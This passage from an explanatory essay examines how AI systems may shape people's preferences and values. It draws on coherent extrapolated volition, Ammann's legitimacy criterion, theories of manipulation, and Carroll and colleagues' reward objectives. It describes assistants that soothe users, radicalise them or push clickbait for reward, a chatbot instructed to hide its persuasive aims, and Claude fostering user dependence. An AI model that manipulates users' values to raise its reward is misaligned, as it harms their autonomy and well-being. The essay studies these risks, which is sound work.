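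Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to be uncertain and introduced three rough measures of the difficulty. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can only predict a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

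All three give the AI less reason to act, and they count more heavily against steering people towards a particular future than against preventing one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

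If the extrapolations are too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. Yudkowsky would let the designers vary how far the AI extrapolates and have it work through the questions in a second order. If that failed too, they should accept that humanity does not want anything in this sense. He warned against trying many definitions in search of a welcome answer.

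By these rules, Alice's two verdicts would be a case of spread, and the AI would not choose between them. That is sensible for an AI that can leave a matter alone, but Alice's assistant has to respond when she asks for a burger tonight. Yudkowsky did not intend distant extrapolation for everyday help. He thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's answer if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

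### Yudkowsky's later doubts

Yudkowsky describes the proposal in the essay as already obsolete. Two days after first writing it, he decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in the initial procedure, because they could make that procedure too hard to replace with a better one. These rules included the AI's caution about positive steering.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, presents the proposal as an ideal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. It advises against trying this with a first advanced AI and recommends giving that AI limited tasks instead.

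The page also responds to the worry that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict. If they differ only about pizza toppings, the AI should leave toppings alone. If they don't even agree that people should survive, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly. That conclusion is plausible for survival, but the more freely designers can reject a definition because its result looks wrong, the more they rely on their own present judgement.

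In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". In this model, delegates for different views bargain with one another, and in the version Cederborg criticised, a randomly chosen delegate gets complete control if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed bargaining is:

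0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would therefore do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out random selection as the fallback, and added that coherent extrapolated volition "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway. Cederborg's objection is about how to combine different people's wishes, and doesn't address whether reflection can settle what one person should want.

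### Why the choice of procedure is partly up to us

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that there may be no single correct way to idealise even one person's values. He compares people with a robot whose programmers have written its goal into a particular place in its code. One could make the robot better informed without changing its goal. In people, desires, habits and intuitions are tangled together, with no separate goal to hold fixed, so a procedure for improving them also helps determine which values result.

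Anyone who appeals to what a person would endorse on reflection has to say which procedures count as reflection and which as brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. After reading it, they would think it had helped them see the truth, but beforehand they might regard it as a threat. Telling the altruist to reflect carefully does not settle whether they should read it.

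Full information would not settle what a person would endorse on reflection. A being that knew everything would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. The present Carlsmith has to decide whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information also would not tell the being how to resolve its own conflicts. If it had a cruel desire and also wished to be rid of it, the facts would not determine which desire it should act on.

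Relying on people's own views about how to reflect may not work, because people are often torn about this too, and some would choose a procedure that shut out new information for good. Replying that they would choose differently after better reflection is circular, because we still have to say what makes reflection better. It is not enough that the person approves of the procedure afterwards. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing, since it led them to what they now value most.

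Yudkowsky had noticed this circularity in 2004. He wrote that an AI cannot begin by asking what people would mean by "wiser" if they were wiser, but it can ask what they would mean if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting selves the same question. This gives the process a starting point. But if early steps affect later ones, as they did for Alice, the result still depends on which steps the designer chose.

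Carlsmith concludes that people cannot always discover their values by working out what some hypothetical self would think. At some point they have to choose which hypothetical selves to trust, and that choice partly creates their values. One of his friends was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

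This conclusion fits the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these values may have no common measure. If so, Alice may not already have a verdict for careful thought to uncover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change.

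Reflection is still useful, because it can correct mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. Carlsmith also accepts that very different idealised selves may reject some of the same things. None of the selves he finds remotely plausible would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. If a person would reject an option under every reasonable way of reflecting, they have good reason to avoid it, even if those ways lead to different conclusions about most other things.

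For Alice, this might rule out an assistant that lied to her about her blood tests, since both versions of her could object to that. It would not settle whether she should put health or ease first, which is the question she set out to answer. Reflection may be most useful where a change rests on a mistake or leads to something nearly everyone would reject, and least useful where someone has come to care about a different, decent kind of life. People with firm convictions may also have more reason to limit how much they rely on it than people with no settled view, because they risk giving up something they think worth defending.

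### When an AI predicts or guides the reflection

Philosophers mostly use the fully informed self as a thought experiment. An AI could try to carry it out, either by talking Alice through the arguments or by predicting what she would conclude. Either way, the AI may influence the conclusion that is supposed to authorise its actions.

An assistant that guides Alice has to choose what to bring up first, how to word it and when to stop. In the example above, it could produce either endorsement by choosing which month came first, without lying or leaving anything out. Alice's approval of the result would still be sincere and informed. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's satisfaction, and she is easier to satisfy when she puts ease first, the assistant has an incentive to start with the carefree month.

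Chatbots and writing assistants have shifted people's views in experiments, which makes this a practical concern, although none of the experiments tested an AI that was helping someone reflect. Such an AI might do less harm because it presents more than one side, or it might have more influence because people trust it to be fair.

An AI that predicts what Alice would conclude still has to choose a procedure to simulate, though prediction seems safer because the AI doesn't have to talk to her first. If it then tells her that on reflection she would put ease first, she may adopt that view because she trusts the prediction. If it acts on the prediction without telling her, she has no chance to object. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that kept quiet, because he guessed that arguing with people, or even showing them its reasoning, would harm them by discouraging them from working out their own philosophies.

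An AI that stays silent still influences the people whose views it is predicting, because its actions change them. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that the output of his procedure would be a major force shaping the future it was trying to predict, and that he was still looking for a way to avoid an infinite regress. Arbital gives this as one reason not to ask an AI what civilisation will believe in a thousand years. Asking what people would believe by then if the AI did nothing is no better, because they might have accidentally altered their brains into permanent bliss.

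People could inspect the verdict before the AI acts on it, but they may then be tempted to overrule anything they dislike. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its conclusions and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. It proposes letting one person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", so that nobody can adjust the details. If Alice did this for her own case, her present self could veto her reflective self's verdict, and might block a change she would have been right to accept.

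A more limited use of AI would be to simulate Alice's reflection in several orders and report where the results agree. Alice would then learn that her answer depends on which month comes first, and could take that into account when deciding. Someone would still have to choose which orders to simulate and how to present the results, and an assistant with a stake in her answer could leave out those that don't suit it. It would be better to give that job to a separate system with no stake in her decision.

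## Judging how a change came about

Each test so far relies on the judgement of the person's earlier self, their later self or an improved version of them. A strong enough influence can shape that judgement as well as the person's values, which is a reason to look at how the change happened instead.

The researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever values result. Ammann takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. For example, a voter can accept that an election was fair and still think the winner is a bad choice. Ammann prefers to judge the process because a person whose values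 have changed would also judge the result by a different standard.

### Daniel and Elsa

Daniel finds jazz boring. He once secretly slept through parts of a jazz concert he went to with a friend who loves the music. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but eventually he comes to love jazz as much as his friend does.

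Elsa also starts out with no taste for jazz. She joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. She comes to love it too.

Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, so whatever is wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it came about. For Ammann, the difference is how far each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped after any concert. Elsa may have chosen freely to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose.

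Ammann considers another case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz. Nobody drugged Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the system was probably serving its owner's commercial interests. Compulsive viewing may also have made it harder to stop and think.

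Alice is in a similar position. She could have stopped using her assistant at any time, but she didn't know it was making her care less about her health, so she couldn't correct the change. To meet Ammann's criterion, a person therefore has to understand roughly what is happening as well as be free to leave.

### Cases that strain the criterion

One reader of Ammann's argument considered a simpler rule, that a change is illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain. This rules out changes caused by an iron rod through the skull or by heroin, but the reader realised that it also rules out those caused by antidepressants, which can change what a depressed person cares about. Requiring that the person take the drug voluntarily may not be enough, because a patient might volunteer without knowing that the drug will give them schizophrenia, as it does to very few people.

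Requiring people to know and accept the result in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. The reader imagined a pill that earns whoever takes it $1 million and makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Someone who takes one pill after another chooses each knowingly and could stop at any point, so they seem to meet Ammann's criterion, but each pill makes them slightly more willing to take the next.

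Ordinary drug treatment for depression does better, because the patient hears what to expect, tries the drug for a while and reviews the results with a doctor. Refusing treatment isn't neutral, since depression, which nobody chooses, also changes what people want.

Small children can't direct or stop their parents' teaching of values. Since it would be absurd to call every upbringing illegitimate, the criterion needs a separate rule for people who can't yet direct much. One possible rule is that an upbringing should leave the child able to question its lessons later. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that fails this rule. A woman has been raised to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. She has learned to distrust the reactions that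 might have led her to question what she was taught.

People rarely decide to fall in love and often can't stop when they want to, yet hardly anyone thinks it illegitimate to come to care for a partner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation and may even require it. A defender of Ammann's criterion could reply that lovers still control what strengthens their feelings, since they can see less of each other, listen to their friends or decline to move in together. If that is enough, people only need to control their exposure to the cause of a change, rather than the change itself.

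Another reader asked about changes that a person would welcome but could not reverse, comparing them to a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. If both the present person and their idealised self would approve of the change, it might be acceptable even though nobody could correct its course. Ammann found this appealing but doubted that each person has a single idealised self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. Ammann also admitted that the criterion is unambitious. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out, but Ammann would rather lose some good changes than risk much worse ones.

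That caution makes sense for a button that affects everyone, but it is too strict for individuals, who often take irreversible steps such as adoption. The important thing in those cases seems to be that the person could investigate and turn back before the step became irreversible.

Other readers thought the line between Daniel and Elsa was too sharp. One pointed out that people take on the values of nearly every group they join, at first as a mask and later sincerely, and saw nothing wrong with this. Another noted that powerful people have long shaped values for their own ends, as when leaders stir up jingoism or employers teach people to prize career success. Ammann agreed, and replied that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside history, because past influences have already affected what people value and what they can know. If so, an AI that left everyone's values as it found them would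 also preserve the results of past manipulation.

### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Because Daniel doesn't yet value jazz, it is unclear what reason he has to sit through the concerts. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from their old ones, they have only worked out what they already cared about. Otherwise, the new values must have come from accident or outside influence, and the person did not bring them about.

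Callard answers that people often grasp a value partly before they grasp it fully. Someone who happens to live in Osaka may become interested in food because of what they eat there, but turning that interest into a passion takes years of their own effort. Callard calls this work aspiration. Aspirants measure each attempt against the person they hope to become, whose appreciation they can so far only imitate. They know that their own appreciation is defective and want to improve it. *Proleptic Reasons* calls the reasons they act on "proleptic". Some philosophers doubt that aspiration requires a special kind of reason, but Callard's description of the process is useful even if they are right.

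In Callard's account, an aspirant is trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. Aspirants depend heavily on teachers, mentors and friends, so a change can be a person's own even if others contributed a great deal. Callard contrasts this with medical help. A patient knows they want a cure and can leave the rest to the doctor. An aspirant can't hand over the work in this way, because the aim is to see the value for themselves, and until they do, they can't be sure they want it. The helper's support should therefore shrink over time.

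In Callard's account the later self sets the standard, but in Deborah's case the later self's gladness was a bad guide. Elsa's cult could also tell her that she would understand in time. One difference is that Daniel's love of jazz depended on the music itself. If it had had nothing to offer him, weeks of listening would probably have left him bored. The cult's drugs and techniques might have made Elsa love polka just as easily, and when a method can make people love anything, the fact that they now love something is no evidence that it is worth loving.

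### The fox and the grapes

Values can also change in a suspect way without anyone influencing them. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster called the result an adaptive preference, one that a person unconsciously adjusts to fit the options they have. The fox lost his desire because he couldn't have the grapes, so the fact that he no longer wants them doesn't show that keeping him away from them is harmless.

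Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their aims to their circumstances. Colburn considers three ways of distinguishing the two and finds that none works. Both processes have causes, so causation can't separate them. Consciousness can't either, since people form harmless wants such as hunger without noticing. Higher-order preferences also fail as a test because they sometimes result from adaptation themselves, as the obedient wife's may have if her society offered independent women few options.

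Colburn suggests looking for covert influence, meaning influence that explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema makes its audience want ice cream by flashing single frames of it during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they will either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving, and either way the frames alone no longer explain what they want. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach. Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

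We can apply the same test to Alice. If she lost her calm once she learned where it came from, the influence was covert. If she stayed calm, the result would be harder to interpret, because the assistant may also have supplied her reasons for being calm.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to what is possible, and it would be strange to pity her for it. Bruckner judges such preferences by the person's own appraisal of them, though he concedes that he has not worked out how much reflection this requires. The runner easily passes this test, but the obedient wife might pass too, since her upbringing taught her to approve of obedience. The test therefore works best when there is some independent reason to trust the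 person's approval, and examining how the preference formed might provide one.

### Persuasion, teaching, manipulation and coercion

When one party does try to change another, the ways of doing so differ in how they act on the person:

| Form of influence | How it acts on the person | What happens when the person examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence | It succeeds only if the reasons hold up |
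| Teaching | Builds the knowledge and skill to judge | The person becomes better able to disagree with the teacher |
| Manipulation | Works through tricks, misplaced emotions or pressure | It often fails, though guilt trips can work in the open |
| Coercion | Removes options or attaches threats to them | The person may comply without changing their mind |

Coercion alone is a poor way to change values, because someone who obeys a threat usually still wants what they wanted before. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

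Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence, but nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative without being hidden. Others define it as influence that bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that charm can be manipulative but doesn't seem to bypass reason, and that people accept ordinary testimony without consciously reasoning about it, though such testimony is hardly manipulation. A third group defines manipulation as tricking people into false beliefs or unfitting emotions, and a fourth as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug is pressuring the patient without tricking them.

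Rational persuasion has problems too. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that an acceptable process can still have a harmful outcome, for instance when someone lacks important information. A persuader can also give only true and relevant reasons but withhold others. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested raised real considerations about each act but had instructions to hide which way it was pushing. It would count as manipulative if hidden intent is enough for manipulation, but perhaps not if manipulation must bypass reason.

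Definitions of manipulation that require intent are especially hard to apply to AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. Alice's assistant may have had no such purpose, since training simply made soothing replies more likely. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed a definition that fits it better, in which a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows them any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. A system that keeps whatever raises its score, true or false, fits that definition even if it has no plan to deceive. Some philosophers would instead call the designers careless for failing to make sure that the system avoided such methods.

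### A tutor, a therapist and a companion

Suppose an AI tutor replaced Daniel's friend. It picks recordings, explains what to listen for and tells him why some listeners dislike a piece he admires. After a few months he chooses his own music and argues with its recommendations. This fits Callard's picture of help. A tutor that flattered his taste to keep him subscribed might teach him to enjoy the flattery more than the jazz. Switching the tutor off for a month and seeing whether he kept listening to jazz would help to distinguish these cases. But Elsa might go on listening after leaving her cult, so passing this check would not prove that a change was legitimate.

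Good intentions don't fully excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers and makes her better at thinking for herself. One can believe that the student gained autonomy overall and still think the teacher should have looked for an honest way to persuade her first.

Therapy is a harder case, since clients often come to change what they feel or want and are in a poor state to supervise the process. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, whose approach aimed to restore people's ability to sense their own values and act on them. They argue that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering people if it replaces their value judgements with its own. They worry about what deference leads to rather than deference itself, because children properly defer to parents and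 some adults choose to give others authority over them.

Callard's contrast with medicine suggests that this risk varies with the problem. A man who is afraid of lifts knows he wants to lose the fear, so he can leave the method to an AI therapist, but a woman who no longer knows whether she wants to save her marriage can't leave that question to anyone else. Sharma and colleagues write that each person must discover their own values, which fits a client who has lost touch with something they already cared about. It fits the woman less well if she is trying to become someone who cares about new things. An AI therapist that only reflected her present values could keep her from changing.

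Changes in values brought about by companion chatbots look the most doubtful. In a human relationship, both partners can usually be changed and hurt, and they set its terms together. With a companion chatbot, a company sets the terms and may earn more as the user grows more attached. These differences weaken any defence by analogy with love, which people also can't direct. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which is hard to describe as gradually coming to appreciate something good.

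In some conversations with the general assistant Claude, the support it gives does not decrease over time. Sharma and colleagues describe a cluster of conversations in which users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. The users mostly sent the messages as written and returned immediately for the next one, without learning to write their own. In another cluster, users called the AI "Master" or a similar title and asked its permission for basic decisions.

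### Whether the test can stay neutral about values

Ammann wanted to object to what happened to Elsa without taking a view on jazz. That is possible for jazz, and probably for most tastes, careers and faiths. But the criterion can't be neutral about every value, because it gives weight to directing one's own life. A monk may regard giving up that control as the best thing they ever did. The criterion can allow for this if the monk chose obedience freely and could leave, but it then accepts obedience only on the condition that it is chosen, and the monk may think obedience should come before choice.

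People also make judgements about values when they judge how a change came about. If manipulation means producing unfitting emotions, then whether a guilt trip is manipulative depends on whether the person has something to feel guilty about. Saying that Daniel's love of jazz responds to the music assumes that the music has something worth responding to. The writer Sarah Skwire criticised *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, on similar grounds. She suggested that they call certain sales practices manipulative because they think the resulting purchases are irrational. An AI developer could make the same mistake and treat every conversion it disliked as a sign of tampering.

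One reader of Ammann's argument proposed tolerating a wide range of values and using common sense to rule out only those outside it. Someone replied that the limits of that range are hard to set and that common sense has changed dramatically over the centuries. Some limit on results still seems necessary, because a person could reason freely and patiently into a taste for cruelty, and others would have good grounds to stop them from acting on it. But the process that led them there could still be legitimate, just as a fair election can produce a terrible government. We can judge the two separately, using legitimacy to assess whether anyone wronged the person and ordinary morality to assess what that person may do to others.

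### When one side understands the other far better

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI has over how people form preferences, the stronger the safeguards should be. These safeguards include disclosure, reversibility, reflective endorsement, a way to contest what the system does and independent measures of well-being. Disclosure and reversibility, along with consent, are the obvious ways to apply a process test, but all three assume that the weaker party can use them.

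Disclosure helps people who can connect the notice with what is happening to them. Alice can't learn from a label saying that an assistant may influence its users which of a thousand kind remarks changed her, and warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. Developers would still be responsible for deliberate influence even if they argued that some influence is unavoidable because an assistant has to mention something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a packed train who is bound to bump into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

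Consent has to come before the influence it authorises. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so if Alice agrees in month six, after five months of soothing, her agreement does little to justify those months. Her agreement on the first day was free of that influence, but she had little idea what she was agreeing to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that transformative choices may limit what an assistant can permissibly advise, and may affect how it should present the advice and whether it should wait for the user to ask.

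Reversibility is the weakest of the three when applied to values. Alice can delete the app, but that won't make her care about her health again, and she would first have to want to care. Someone who has taken fifty of the million-dollar pills and has a working antidote would also have to want to take it.

For these reasons the safeguards can't rest mainly on the user. Independent measures of well-being, such as Alice's blood tests, would help because they don't depend on how content she is, although someone has to decide what counts as well-being. Outsiders could also examine what the developer rewards. An auditor can find out whether a company trains its assistant on approval or on time spent, and this is easier than finding out what Alice understood on a given evening.

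## Objectives that limit an AI's influence on preferences

If a company trains its assistant on approval, an auditor will want to know what it could reward instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. Real-time reward and final reward gave the AI a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Five of the other six change whose scores count, how far ahead the AI plans, or which policies it may use. Each sum below runs over the steps t = 0 to H − 1.

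| Objective | What the AI maximises | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | If only the original person's scores count, the AI seems to gain nothing by changing them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | People change without AI too, so the AI should use the preferences they would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's cognitive states as they would be under inaction | With influence ruled out, the AI can safely please the person as they are at each step |
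| Myopic reward | R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) for the current step alone | An AI that ignores the future has no reason to prepare someone for it |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*) | If one set of preferences, θ*, is the correct one, it should score everything |

### Holding someone to their original preferences

Initial reward works well for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the AI then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his natural state, the AI converts him again, against his wishes at that point. This is a form of lock-in, in which the AI prevents present values from being revised later.

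Developers come close to optimizing initial reward when they record what a user wants at one time and then train a system against that record over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a client who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, a robot and a human cook together in a video game. The human cares about the score and likes delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot trained on initial reward would stop the human from picking up an onion, even when using one would raise their score.

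Updating the record may not solve this, since a converted Bob would ask for more of the same. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that constantly updates its record of the user's values. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values, while the assistant's influence pulls the user a fraction α of the way back towards the record.

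If a user's values shift by one unit and nothing else affects them afterwards, then under these equations the user's values and the record converge at λ/(λ + α). If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.2, the user keeps only a third of the change. To keep most of it, the user needs the record to update faster (λ) than the assistant pulls (α). The pull is an assumption, and Tomašev and colleagues studied its effects mathematically and in simulation, not with real users.

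### Derek and the life of a poet

Initial reward can also lead a person to abandon the preferences it was meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

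An assistant trained on initial reward uses the ambitious Derek's scores throughout, so it urges him to become a poet and then to remain one. As a poet, he scores each step of that life at −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step of encouragement and poetry at 10, and both versions of him score inaction in his present life at 0. Over ten steps, the assistant's total is 100. But if Derek scores each step as he lives it, he gives 10 for the first and −10 for each of the other nine, a total of −80. Inaction would have scored 0 by either method.

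The argument for initial reward assumes that an AI would change Derek only to get better scores from the person he becomes. Here, the change is a side effect of giving the original Derek what he wants, so ignoring his later preferences doesn't prevent it. Ignoring them also means that his later unhappiness never lowers the assistant's total reward, so the assistant has no reason to stop, however miserable he becomes.

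Derek accepted from the start that poetry might make him unhappy. That is a good reason to help him try it, but a weaker reason to keep him writing after he has lost the ambition, because an unhappy poet who still wants to write is in a different position from one who wants to stop.

### Why the other objectives fail

Natural-shifts reward allows for ordinary change. If Alice would have had a 30% chance of losing interest in her diet by next year without the assistant, the uninterested Alice gets 30% of the weight when that year's outcomes are scored. This avoids holding her to her original preferences, but it doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have stayed ambitious and not written, so the ambitious Derek gets all the weight and the assistant again makes him a poet.

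The same thing happens with clickbait. A user who had seen only honest news would still trust the recommendations and would score a misleading headline above an honest one. The system uses this hypothetical user's scores, so it shows clickbait at every step, even as the actual user becomes disillusioned. Under natural-shifts reward, the system also doesn't help people improve beyond what they would have managed alone. For example, it doesn't nudge the tired Diana to exercise.

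Constrained real-time reward protects both Bob and Derek, but it is very restrictive. Cognitive states include beliefs and moods, so an assistant changes Alice's cognitive state by telling her that her train is cancelled. Read strictly, the constraint rules out informing, teaching or comforting anyone who would not have changed in the same way without the AI. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it permits only inaction.

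Myopic reward protects Bob in his natural state but still allows clickbait and other influence that earns reward immediately. It doesn't protect Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, because each new conspiracy theory pleases him at once. A myopic assistant also encourages Derek, because his ambition makes him score encouragement highly at the time.

Privileged reward depends on choosing the right θ*, which could be the person's preferences on a particular day or those of an idealised self, as in coherent extrapolated volition. If designers choose the ambitious Derek's preferences, the result is again the unhappy poet, so an AI can push someone away from the preferences its designers privileged. A general rule for choosing θ* is also hard to find, because many people would privilege Bob's original preferences but Diana's changed ones, even though the scores in both cases follow the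 same pattern. Designers could settle these two cases by hand, but not every case that will arise for a general-purpose assistant.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among a person's selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as high as inaction:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ

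EU(π; θ) is the expected total score of policy π if θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Unlike real-time reward, this rule doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's.

The rule allows some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule does not determine which.

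Bob's selves do not agree in this way. If the system shows him conspiracy theories once in ten steps and does nothing otherwise, his natural self's total falls from 0 to −100. The policy therefore fails, however much the converted Bob would have enjoyed it. The system can only show him this material or do nothing, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Even if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and asks for more, his natural self can still veto it. For the same reason, the system does not nudge Diana.

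Vetoes may become more common as AI becomes more capable, because an AI that could change people in more ways would have to satisfy more reachable selves. A self counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including one that no decent developer would use. If an assistant could manipulate Alice into hating vegetables, the preferences of that possible Alice help determine whether it may suggest a salad today. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action satisfies every reachable self, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a feed that promotes conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out many tutors and trainers.

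Another example in the paper's appendix shows that the rule can also permit harmful influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, after which he wants three units and drinks two. Every possible version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so the rule permits the AI to frighten him. But the anxious Charlie scores his new situation at −5. Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent case showed the same flaw in asking both the earlier and the later self for approval.

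### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability all require a definition of inaction. Carroll and colleagues assume that one exists, and advise particular caution where inaction is hard to define. In the clickbait example, they treat showing honest news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' upvotes would probably show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, constrained real-time reward would require the system to disillusion its users, since they would have become disillusioned anyway.

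For an assistant that Alice uses every day, inaction could mean at least three things. It could mean that the assistant goes silent from now on, but losing something she relies on would affect her too. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about losing their AI as the end approached. Inaction could also mean that Alice had never used the assistant, but nobody can observe the life she would have led, and she might have used a rival company's product instead. Or it could mean a plain assistant that answers her questions and never brings anything up, though even that assistant has to choose its words. The same soothing remark could count as a large influence against one of these baselines and a small one against another.

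Experiments can estimate some baselines. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections in which removing people's access to Facebook reduced their news consumption and political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Such a study measures the average effect of taking away a product people already use, so it can't show how a particular user would have developed without it, or what someone who had never joined would be like.

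A baseline can also be bad for the person. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention works poorly if addiction, discrimination or violence already shapes what they want. An AI that left such a person's preferences alone would preserve the harm.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so designers should govern how preferences change instead of trying to prevent change. They criticise unambiguous desirability because it often recommends inaction. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the AI estimates a person's true well-being and tries to increase it, but may use only policies that meet five constraints.

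| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values must not conflict too much over time |
| Reflective endorsement | The person must not be too dissatisfied when looking back at the end |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences must stay within set distances of a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences must not be expected to grow |
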